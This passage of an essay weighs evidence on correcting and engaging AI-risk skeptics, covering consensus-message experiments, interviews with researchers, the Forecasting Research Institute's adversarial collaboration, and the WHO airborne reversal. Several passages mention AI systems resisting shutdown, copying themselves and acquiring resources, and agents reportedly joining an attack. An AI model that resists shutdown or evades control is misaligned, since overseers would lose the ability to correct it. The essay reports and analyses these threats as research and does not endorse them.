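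In a smaller study of a more expert audience, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers in 2022 to read essays and talks that argue for taking AI risk seriously. Participants tended to prefer pieces written by other machine-learning researchers in the field's own terms. The study had few participants and no control group, so it cannot show that any of the texts changes minds, though it can help in choosing which ones to try.

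The climate experiments are a poor guide to a consensus message about extinction, because they used a figure near 100%. An honest AI message would have to use a figure like 51%, the share of respondents in AI Impacts' 2024 round who put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), researchers told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did, and beliefs followed perceived consensus. If people move toward the number they hear, a 51% message would raise concern in someone who assumed that only a few eccentrics worried about AI, but might lower it in someone who had read that experts were united in alarm.

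A message about a narrower claim could use a higher number, such as the 72% of AI Impacts' respondents who wanted more AI safety research. But adding the 88% message did not increase worry about the climate, so there is little reason to expect the 72% figure to have much effect. Communicators could test this cheaply by showing one group the full wording of the survey result, another group a skeptic's argument with a reply, and a third group neither, then asking all three groups again after a month.

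In their rebuttal experiments, Schmid and Betsch could count a change in attitude as a success because they knew that vaccines are safe and that humans are warming the climate. In a dispute about whether an advanced AI would seek power, nobody knows which change in attitude would be an improvement, so a rebuttal might persuade most of its readers of something false.

Dysomeria is also an invented disease, so the vaccine against it had no real safety record. Participants who accepted the topic rebuttal did so because a speaker for science said the evidence was clear. Trusting such a speaker is reasonable in a mature field, but the experiment shows how far a confident reply can persuade people who have no way to check it. A skeptic with the same manner and a similar title could presumably be as persuasive, and several skeptics about AI risk are distinguished computer scientists.

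Technique rebuttals need particular care for the same reason. A perfectly safe vaccine is impossible, but the Finnish skeptic wants reproducible studies before governments spend money on AI risk, and many fields provide those. A critic who called this an impossible standard would be dodging the argument. Schmid and Betsch's list of techniques also includes false logic and the selective use of evidence, and each side of the AI debate could accuse the other of both. Technique rebuttals are safest when people can see the fault without settling the larger dispute, such as when someone quotes a survey question without its most important words.

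These limits matter less for claims that the evidence has already settled. For those claims, the experiments suggest replying in detail, soon and more than once, but expecting modest results. For example, learning that hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack may correct a person's beliefs about what has happened without changing their views on extinction or regulation.

### Trust after a confident mistake

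Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on communicating uncertainty and found that the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. Giving a range or a probability usually does no harm, while reporting that experts disagree often makes a message less persuasive. Communicators are often tempted to leave out doubts because they fear the public will take doubt for ignorance, but the review also notes the opposite argument, that people need to know about uncertainty to make informed decisions.

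Other evidence broadly supports this. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants on how to report uncertain facts, such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. A later analysis of 43 articles found that admitting gaps in scientific knowledge made communicators slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations. Reporting disagreement among experts did not reduce credibility, but it moved attitudes 0.12 standard deviations away from the message's position. Consensus messages increase belief by the same amount on average, so an honest account of a divided field might reduce support for a campaign's position by about five people in every hundred.

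Those experiments end before anyone learns whether the message was right. In *When evidence changes* (2024), Charlotte Dries and colleagues had participants read health information about COVID-19, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was, and then told them that the evidence had changed. People who had read about the uncertainty at the start lost less trust. A British trial of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, led by Eleonore Batteux, had a similar result.

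Both experiments took a few minutes to simulate what normally takes months or years, and their participants had little invested in the source. They are still more relevant to AI than most research on climate messages, because the climate consensus is very unlikely to be reversed, while some confident statements about AI will turn out to be wrong. A speaker who is 97% sure of a claim risks little by stating it flatly, but one who is 60% sure will be wrong four times in ten and may lose more trust than the small gain in persuasion is worth.

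A message can state uncertainty and still be specific. A campaigner who says that surveyed researchers gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2042 will have nothing to retract if it hasn't arrived in 2043, while one who announces that experts expect it by 2042 will look foolish.

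## Whether engaging skeptics resolves disagreement

Most experiments on correction measure what onlookers believe after reading a message, and don't involve the skeptics themselves. Engagement lets skeptics reply, which might make either side easier to persuade. There is less evidence for this than there is on corrections, because every conversation is different and the people who hold them rarely use a control group. The effort required also varies, from an hour-long interview to a joint study that can take months and requires both sides to say in advance what would change their minds.

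### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, a few months before Trötzmüller published his interviews. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences, so they did not come from a movement that already took the risk seriously. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

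Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, AI might be able to do every current human job, including a scientist's or a chief executive's. Gates then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both arguments. Thirty of them said at some point that AI this general would never exist, but nine of the thirty also estimated when it might, at least some of them later in the same conversation.

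Five or six months afterwards, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and got 82 replies. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. If these answers can be taken at face value, that is a good result for an hour's conversation.

The follow-up question did not ask how their beliefs had changed, so a researcher who had found a better reason to dismiss the risk could also have answered yes. People were replying to the interviewer and may have wanted to be polite. Gates also acknowledged that few people had accepted the invitation, which biased the sample toward friendly ones. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unmoved. If none of the 39 people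 who weren't asked had changed their minds, the true share would be 24 of 97, or about 25%.

Gates spent more than 40 hours looking for signs of who would be affected and found almost none. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether the researcher said during the interview that they had changed their mind. Neither their forecast for AGI nor their sympathy for the two arguments predicted it.

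The test of reading materials that Gates ran with Collin Burns helps explain what put researchers off. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling*, the most popular of eight pieces was a series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. The least popular were an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both of which effective altruists tend to admire. Readers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and they wanted empirical evidence. One commenter noticed that the two least popular pieces were also the most direct about extinction. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, agreed with it and learned from it, so a piece could score well on all three by leaving out the claim that skeptics doubt.

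### A guide that asks for objections

In 2023 Gates and Trötzmüller built an interactive guide to reproduce these interviews for people who would never be interviewed. Its five chapters cover when generally capable AI might arrive, the alignment problem, the incentive to avoid shutdown, how AI might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. Most chapters open with an argument, and readers indicate whether they agree. Those who disagree pick an objection from a list and get a short article with possible counterarguments, most of them from the interviews. They then say whether the reply is plausible and return to the chapter. At the end, the guide compares the reader's answers with the average visitor's.

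Unlike Skeptical Science's list, the guide therefore has readers identify their doubts before it shows them replies. Someone who already accepts that AGI is coming can skip the pages about whether it will. The two said they were not necessarily trying to convince people, and also wanted to help readers understand their own views better.

Gates and Trötzmüller still had doubts about the format. Readers can choose only from the listed objections, and each choice brings up a lot of text arguing against it. They wondered whether this would create resistance and might do more harm than good. Trötzmüller also thought that parts of the argument lacked rigor. Nobody has measured how the guide affects its readers' beliefs. Research on backfire effects suggests that resistance is less likely than indifference, but readers whose real objection isn't listed may conclude that nobody has an answer to it.

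### Arguing with a machine

A language model can reply to objections that nobody listed in advance. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. One group then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue against the theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

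The conversations averaged about eight minutes and reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20%. About a quarter of the believers ended up on the doubtful side of the scale. The reduction lasted at least two months, unlike the effects of many consensus messages. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

The model's replies could address each person's own evidence. Two people who think the US government planned the September 11 attacks may have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal will miss at least one of them. In a later experiment by the same team, the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts.

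People might also have listened because they thought a machine had no side in the dispute. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who believed they were debating an AI moved closer to their opponent's view than those who believed they were debating a person. But that was a correlation, and participants may have been more likely to think an opponent was an AI if they had found it reasonable. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* provides better evidence because it randomly varied whether the model was described as an AI or a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way, which suggests that a patient person with the same facts could get similar results.

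These dialogues combine engagement and correction. The skeptic can raise any objection, but only the skeptic can change their mind, and a good objection never reaches the researchers whose theory it damages. Costello and his colleagues also chose beliefs that the evidence already refutes. In the GPT-4 debates, by contrast, the researchers assigned the positions, and the model could argue persuasively for either one. If a program talked people out of their doubts about extinction risk from AI, that would prove only that the program was persuasive. Such a program could be useful for correcting the few skeptical claims about AI that are plainly false, though listeners would have reason to question the company that built it.

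### Debating in front of an audience

Marshall had also suggested public debates. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, staged one in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. The share of the audience agreeing with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Under the rules, the skeptics won because they had gained three points, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

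A vote like this shows only the net change. Three people in every hundred might have switched to the skeptics while everyone else stayed put, or twenty might have switched to the skeptics and seventeen away from them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the format had no control group. A yes-or-no vote also misses anyone who went from thinking disaster likely to thinking it merely possible, because both opinions count as a yes. The two skeptics also made different arguments, and the vote doesn't show which, if either, persuaded people. LeCun argued mainly that engineers would build AI to be controllable, while Mitchell doubted the scenarios themselves and worried that they distracted from present harms.

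The organizers of the Harvard event in March 2026 matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after it. Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes. A moderator then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and others. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 29 people raised their estimates of the risk, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

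People who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Soares co-wrote the survey paper with the moderator, people answered immediately after hearing him, and no prominent skeptic shared the stage. The evening was therefore closer to public correction than to a debate, and it mostly persuaded newcomers, as a persuasive talk might. Ten experts are too few to support much of a conclusion, but their answers give no sign that a public event resolves disagreement among people who already know the arguments.

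### Finding the crux

Double crux is a technique for finding out what two people disagree about, whereas debaters try to win over an audience. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that teaches methods of reasoning. The two people state their disagreement as precisely as they can, and each looks for the belief, or crux, on which their own opinion depends. If both name the same crux, they can stop arguing about everything else and investigate it.

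Suppose Ana wants a hospital to let an AI system schedule operations unsupervised, and Ben doesn't. Ben says the system will occasionally make a dangerous mistake. Ana agrees, but thinks the nurses would notice it in time. Both now think their disagreement depends on what the nurses would notice, and they can test that by planting 20 mistakes in a practice schedule. Before they do, Ben should imagine that the nurses find all 20. If he would still object, perhaps because he thinks a patient should be able to appeal to a person, then he has not found his crux, and the test would not resolve the disagreement.

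The evidence that double crux works comes mostly from people who teach and use it. The method suits some disputes better than others. Ana and Ben can run their test next week, but people who disagree about extinction by 2100 need something they can observe well before then.

### Eight weeks with 22 forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the most thorough attempt to find such a test. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree conduct a joint study and settle its questions and tests in advance. This one followed a 2022 tournament where AI experts and superforecasters had argued about threats to humanity without persuading one another. Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views.

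In April and May 2023 the institute therefore gave 22 people much more time. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other eleven were worried about AI, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. It found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The skeptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essays and other recommended material. The two groups then argued on a private forum, and each participant had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when the tone became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

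Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the economy tiny for at least a million years. The figures below come from the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
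| Skeptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so as a group they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the arguments were not the main reason. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they would have seen without the project. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The institute had no comparison group that only followed the news for eight weeks, so nobody can say how much of the five-point fall is due to the discussions.

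The participants understood one another's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the ones the other side had given. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. Skeptics could explain why a system with almost any goal might want resources and want to avoid shutdown. This is evidence against Yampolskiy's suggestion that skeptics only need to see the arguments. These skeptics had read them, discussed them for weeks and could repeat them, but their median estimate was still far below 1%.

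### How little the cruxes explained

The institute and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that people could check by 2030. The institute turned 33 into forecasting questions for quick answers and studied four in more depth. Participants said how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues give a numerical example of a fairly good crux. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the estimate they started with:

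(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) ≈ 25%

Anyone who expects to be less worried on average in 2030 should already be less worried. A good crux will move the estimate a long way in one direction or the other.

The same rule limits how far the skeptics could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it above 1%:

0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%

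The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organization would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. No single question the project examined explained more than about a tenth of the disagreement.

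The groups mostly needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. Several topics common in public arguments about AI, such as its effect on the economy over the next few years, were poor cruxes for both groups, so people could settle those arguments and still disagree about extinction.

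Several cruxes together might explain more of the gap. The institute could not calculate this because it never asked participants how they would react if several events happened together. Participants may also have imagined different events when they read the same question. For an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine one that defeats a government, while a skeptic might imagine one that only technically meets the definition. The attack on Hugging Face gives researchers a chance to ask the same skeptics whether real misbehavior has changed their views as much as they predicted.

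### Where the disagreement was

The two groups agreed more than their estimates suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically important fields. Both groups also thought AI could well do severe damage over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

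The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed mainly about speed. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents. They also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the skeptics did. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle these differences in outlook.

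Part of the gap may come from the definition of catastrophe. A commenter on the institute's summary thought that extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. But when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%. The project chose people because they disagreed strongly, so its results are weak evidence about readers with no firm opinion, who may be easier to persuade.

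For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because someone trustworthy changing their mind is a sign of new evidence, though loyalty could have the same effect. This finding suggests that one superforecaster who changed their mind might persuade other superforecasters more than another essay from the worried side would.

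Some of the forecasters' earlier predictions have been tested since the project ended. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Across 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. These results give an outsider little basis for deciding which group to trust about 2100.

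### What Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor could agree on

In late 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. They mainly agree that AI will behave as a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI will not be normal if someone builds and deploys it in the near future.

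They also agreed on several unconditional claims. Both sides held that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical infrastructure for now, and that companies should be open about what they are building and submit to audits. They agreed that a secret race to have AI improve itself inside one company would be bad, and that governments should watch for it. They also thought the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, which readers of AI 2027 might not have expected.

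The statement did not settle whether strong AGI is likely to arrive soon. The AI 2027 team thinks it could well come within years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow change described in their earlier essay. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern, in which both sides expected serious consequences from sufficiently powerful AI but disagreed about when and how suddenly they would come.

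Some of the wording has the same weakness as the Cairo conference document, in that each side can read it in its own way. For example, the signatories agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, which may be most of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect but is far less than Kokotajlo expects. The claims about audits and critical systems are more useful because a legislator can write them into a bill, and opponents can no longer dismiss them as demands made only by people who expect the end of the world.

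### Engagement where the science is mature

Marshall's rule assigns engagement to young fields. Climate science offers a test of what it achieves in an old one.

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticized the hockey stick graph and doubted that the temperature records were reliable. Skeptics said that scientists had picked convenient weather stations, adjusted the data to exaggerate the warming, and ignored the heat of growing cities. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth started Berkeley Earth to check the records. Its donors included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who had funded groups that opposed climate policy. The team collected data from about 39,000 stations, far more than earlier studies had used, and developed its own statistical methods.

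In 2011 Berkeley Earth reported that the land had warmed by about one degree Celsius since the 1950s, which matched the existing records. It found that city heat and badly placed stations had little effect on the result. The next year Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that he was a converted skeptic, and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

Other skeptics did not follow him. Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter who ran a popular skeptical website, had promised to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out before peer review, he objected to the early release and to the methods. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the team, publicly disputed how Muller presented the results. Climate scientists said that Muller had confirmed what they already knew.

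Muller's conversion is the clearest in this debate, and his own analysis of the data convinced him. His objection was unusually easy to test because the thermometer readings already existed and a few people could analyze them in two years. Watts also thought he had said what would change his mind, but he had not agreed to the details of the analysis beforehand, which left him free to reject it. The project still gave climatology an independent temperature record, which scientists continue to use alongside the older ones.

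Fourteen years later Curry and Ross McKitrick, one of the critics of the hockey stick, were among five researchers who wrote a report on greenhouse gases for the US Department of Energy. The report, published in July 2025, argued that carbon dioxide was doing less economic harm than most people believed and that aggressive cuts in emissions might do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited it when proposing to repeal the legal basis for much of American climate regulation, the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

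The department invited comments for about a month. Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organized more than 85 scientists, who submitted a chapter-by-chapter reply of more than 400 pages. They argued that the report used evidence selectively, misrepresented studies and repeated claims that other researchers had already answered. In a separate review, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the evidence that greenhouse gases do harm was stronger than in 2009. The energy secretary dissolved the panel in September, while environmental groups were suing over how the department had set it up, and Curry continued to defend the report.

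The exchange failed as a conversation with the five, but the reply gave judges, officials and reporters a detailed answer to every chapter of the report. The agency eventually repealed its finding mainly on legal grounds rather than on the report's science, though it is uncertain how much the reply influenced that choice. Scientists put a great deal of work into the exchange and mostly learned nothing new about the climate, but a one-line correction would have been useless to a judge. Answering skeptics in full can be worthwhile in a mature field too, when their claims are about to guide a government's decision.

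### What the adversaries gained

Adversarial collaboration rarely led participants to give up their original theories either, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025). The study surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and related fields. One said that people don't change their minds much and "just open them a little wider."

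Some participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues had learned that both sides were right under different conditions. One team found that a choice in its own analysis explained part of a dramatic conflict with an existing model. Participants generally reported that the work was harder than an ordinary project, that conflicts were rare and minor, and that the results were better because each side had made the other justify its choices. However, they were describing their own work, and nobody who had started a collaboration and abandoned it responded, so the survey probably missed the most bitter disputes.

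People arguing about extinction cannot run another experiment next month, as psychologists usually can. The forecasters did gain a better idea of which arguments to stop having. Campaigners who want to persuade skeptics of this kind can spend less time on whether AI will soon transform the economy and more on careful tests of whether systems evade human control. Skeptics can use the same tests to reassure the worried, whose estimates would also fall after years of good results.

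The forecasters could also agree on some precautions without agreeing on a probability. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance called for the same policy, because both were far too high. Others in the group might not have gone that far, and the size of the risk still matters when a precaution requires a large sacrifice, such as halting advanced research. It matters much less for audits or for keeping AI out of critical systems, which both camps in *Asterisk* endorsed.

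The institute also has the participants' short-term predictions in writing, with definitions fixed in advance, which makes them harder to disown than Watts's promise. Most of the questions will resolve by 2030. If one group's short-term predictions prove more accurate, people will still have to decide how much that supports its forecast for 2100.

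## The costs of correcting too early and too late

A researcher deciding whether to answer a skeptic in public can err by "correcting" a claim that later proves true or by leaving a false claim unanswered while people act on it. Waiting for more evidence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more harmful, so the right time to speak depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do.

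### A break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the skeptical claim is false, B the gain from correcting a false claim, and C the loss from correcting a true one, both compared with saying nothing. The expected gain from a correction is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Correction pays when the gain is larger:

pB > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives

p > C ÷ (B + C)

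| Loss from correcting a true claim | Correction pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| C = B | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| C = 4B | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |
| C = 19B | 19 ÷ 20 = 95% |

This is an illustration, because B and C are hard to measure. B depends on how many people would have believed the false claim, how they would have acted on it, and how many of them a correction can reach. C includes the harm to people who follow bad advice and the trust the corrector loses.

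The loss of trust matters most when a correction persuades few people. Suppose a correction would do one unit of good if right and one unit of harm if wrong, and that being wrong would do two more units of harm through lost trust. B is then 1 and C is 3, so the threshold is 75%. If the correction persuades only a tenth as many people but a mistake would lose just as much trust, B falls to 0.1 and C to 2.1, and the threshold rises to about 95%. Most corrections have modest effects, so people who issue them need to be surer than they might expect.

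Admitting uncertainty can lower the threshold. If C is 4B, and more cautious wording reduces the benefit by a tenth but halves the loss, the threshold falls from 80% to 2 ÷ 2.9, or about 69%. The experiments on trust suggest that this tradeoff is possible, although nobody has measured it for AI.

### How much evidence is enough

The rule is a simple version of the argument from inductive risk, that the evidence a scientist should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the problem that way.

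One could reply that scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 60%, which raises the same problem. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rough estimate commits a scientist to much less than a flat yes or no. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that in practice they cannot avoid value judgments.

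In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) responded to a related objection that the people who apply a scientific result should be the ones to weigh the consequences of error. She argued that the public treats what scientists affirm as authoritative, so a mistaken statement can do damage before anyone else has weighed anything. Researchers also make judgments that outsiders never see. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists later re-examined the same liver slides twice and counted different numbers of tumors each time. For the last count, which the paper industry had requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards. Calling every borderline growth harmless may leave the public exposed to a carcinogen, while calling them all cancerous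 may burden industry with needless regulation.

The possibility of extinction is a good reason to ask for strong proof before anyone calls an AI system safe, but it does not make extinction more likely.

### "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne"

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, posted those words on 28 March 2020. In the accompanying graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), WHO explained that the virus spreads mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and told people to stay a metre apart and disinfect surfaces.

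WHO had reasons for wanting a simple message. Doctors traditionally reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which can stay infectious in the air for up to two hours. Protective equipment was in short supply worldwide, and *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a study of how infection-control experts handled the question, reports that officials were wearing scarce hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks. WHO's director-general had also caused confusion on 11 February, when he called the coronavirus airborne at a press conference and then withdrew the word.

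The evidence in March did not support calling the claim a fact. The Washington Examiner's *World Health Organization insists coronavirus not an airborne disease* pointed out at the time that a laboratory study published that month had found that the virus could plausibly spread through aerosols, particles small enough to float. WHO's advice to hospitals was also less definite than its message to the public. Michigan Public (2020) reported the same day that WHO thought airborne spread might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. WHO could accurately have said that droplets seemed to be the main route and that nobody yet knew how much the virus spread through the air.

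Aerosol specialists had been worried for weeks. On 7 February, Junji Cao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Australian-based physicist Lidia Morawska that authorities might not recognize the danger, according to the specialists' own account, as summarized by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center in Minnesota. Medical Brief reports that Morawska's group emailed WHO on 1 April and met its officials by video two days later. In July, 239 scientists in 32 countries published an open letter asking WHO to revise its advice. WHO answered that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage.

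WHO then changed its position by degrees. *Changing views of how COVID spreads* gives the dates:

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended in the air or travel more than a metre |
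| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for how the virus spreads |

The claim WHO had labelled false was therefore true. Julian Tang, a virologist who advised WHO on a later report about how respiratory infections spread, called the report "a complete U-turn", according to the health magazine POZ.

The harm caused by the mistake is harder to establish, even in hindsight, because nobody can observe the same pandemic with better advice. *How did we get here*, a history of research on droplets and aerosols, notes that WHO and other agencies recommended close-fitting N95 respirators for health workers only during procedures such as intubation. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO admits airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2 is occurring*, even after the July change WHO told people to wear masks only within a metre of others, which one aerosol researcher called "very bad advice" for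 badly ventilated rooms. But Dale Fisher, an infectious-disease physician who chaired the steering committee of WHO's outbreak network, doubted that the confusion had a defining effect on the pandemic.

The break-even rule also leaves out how a confident statement affects the person who makes it. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2022), who cited the WHO message as a particularly bad example of overconfidence, warns that people come to believe their own certainty, resist evidence against it and find it harder to admit a mistake. WHO took almost 21 months to change its message from "NOT airborne" to "airborne". Pride is one possible cause of the delay, but the evidence was also improving and scientists disagreed about what the word meant.

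In this case, WHO was correcting the people who gave the warning, so the lesson applies to an agency or company that assures the public that an AI system cannot do something dangerous, as well as to campaigners who correct skeptics. Either may have consulted the wrong specialists. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* reports that most of WHO's expert group on preventing infection were hospital clinicians, and that they engaged little with evidence about how the virus moves through air. Safety researchers could similarly overlook evidence from economists who study how companies adopt technology, and machine-learning researchers could overlook evidence from security specialists.

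### The origin of the virus

On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a statement by 27 scientists in support of their Chinese colleagues. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories" that the COVID-19 virus did not have a natural origin, and wrote that scientists who had analyzed its genome overwhelmingly concluded that it came from wildlife.

A natural origin was a reasonable hypothesis at the time. The SARS virus of 2002 had come from animals, and researchers had just described a bat virus whose genome was about 96% identical to that of the new virus. But nobody had found an infected animal that could have passed the virus to people, and no outside team had inspected the records of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. A genome can also be better evidence against deliberate engineering than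 against an accident, because a natural virus that a researcher caught in the laboratory or while collecting samples might look much the same as one that spread from an animal at a market.

The signatories declared no competing interests. Peter Daszak, who had organized the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that had funded work at the Wuhan institute. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021, 16 months after the statement.

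On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others, Facebook expanded its list of false claims about COVID-19 and its vaccines, and said it would remove posts claiming that the virus was man-made or manufactured. In May, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. On 26 May President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies to report on the question within 90 days, and Facebook announced the same day that it would no longer remove claims that the virus was man-made.

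The reversal did not mean that the claim had been proved true. That August, the intelligence agencies reported that the virus had not been developed as a weapon, but they were divided on whether the first infection came from an animal or a laboratory incident. In June 2025, a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favored spillover from animals, though it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not supplied. The *Lancet* scientists may well be right about the origin.

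The two COVID-19 cases involve different errors. WHO denied something that was true, while the *Lancet* signatories claimed more certainty than they had about a question that remains unresolved. Much of the loss of trust in the second case came while the answer was unknown, so C must include the harm from overstating certainty, even if the claim is right, as well as the harm when a corrected claim proves true.

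Both the statement and the public argument that followed also blurred claims that needed separate answers. A biological weapon, an engineered virus and an accidental infection with a natural virus are three different hypotheses, and evidence against one may have little bearing on another. A list of "AI myths" could make the same mistake by grouping the claim that AI cannot deceive people, which experiments can refute, with Newport's doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, which remains open. Deleting the doubtful claims would be even worse. Unlike deletion, a published reply leaves the skeptic free to answer and expose a mistake in it, which is the test Mill thought justified confidence.

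### Asbestos

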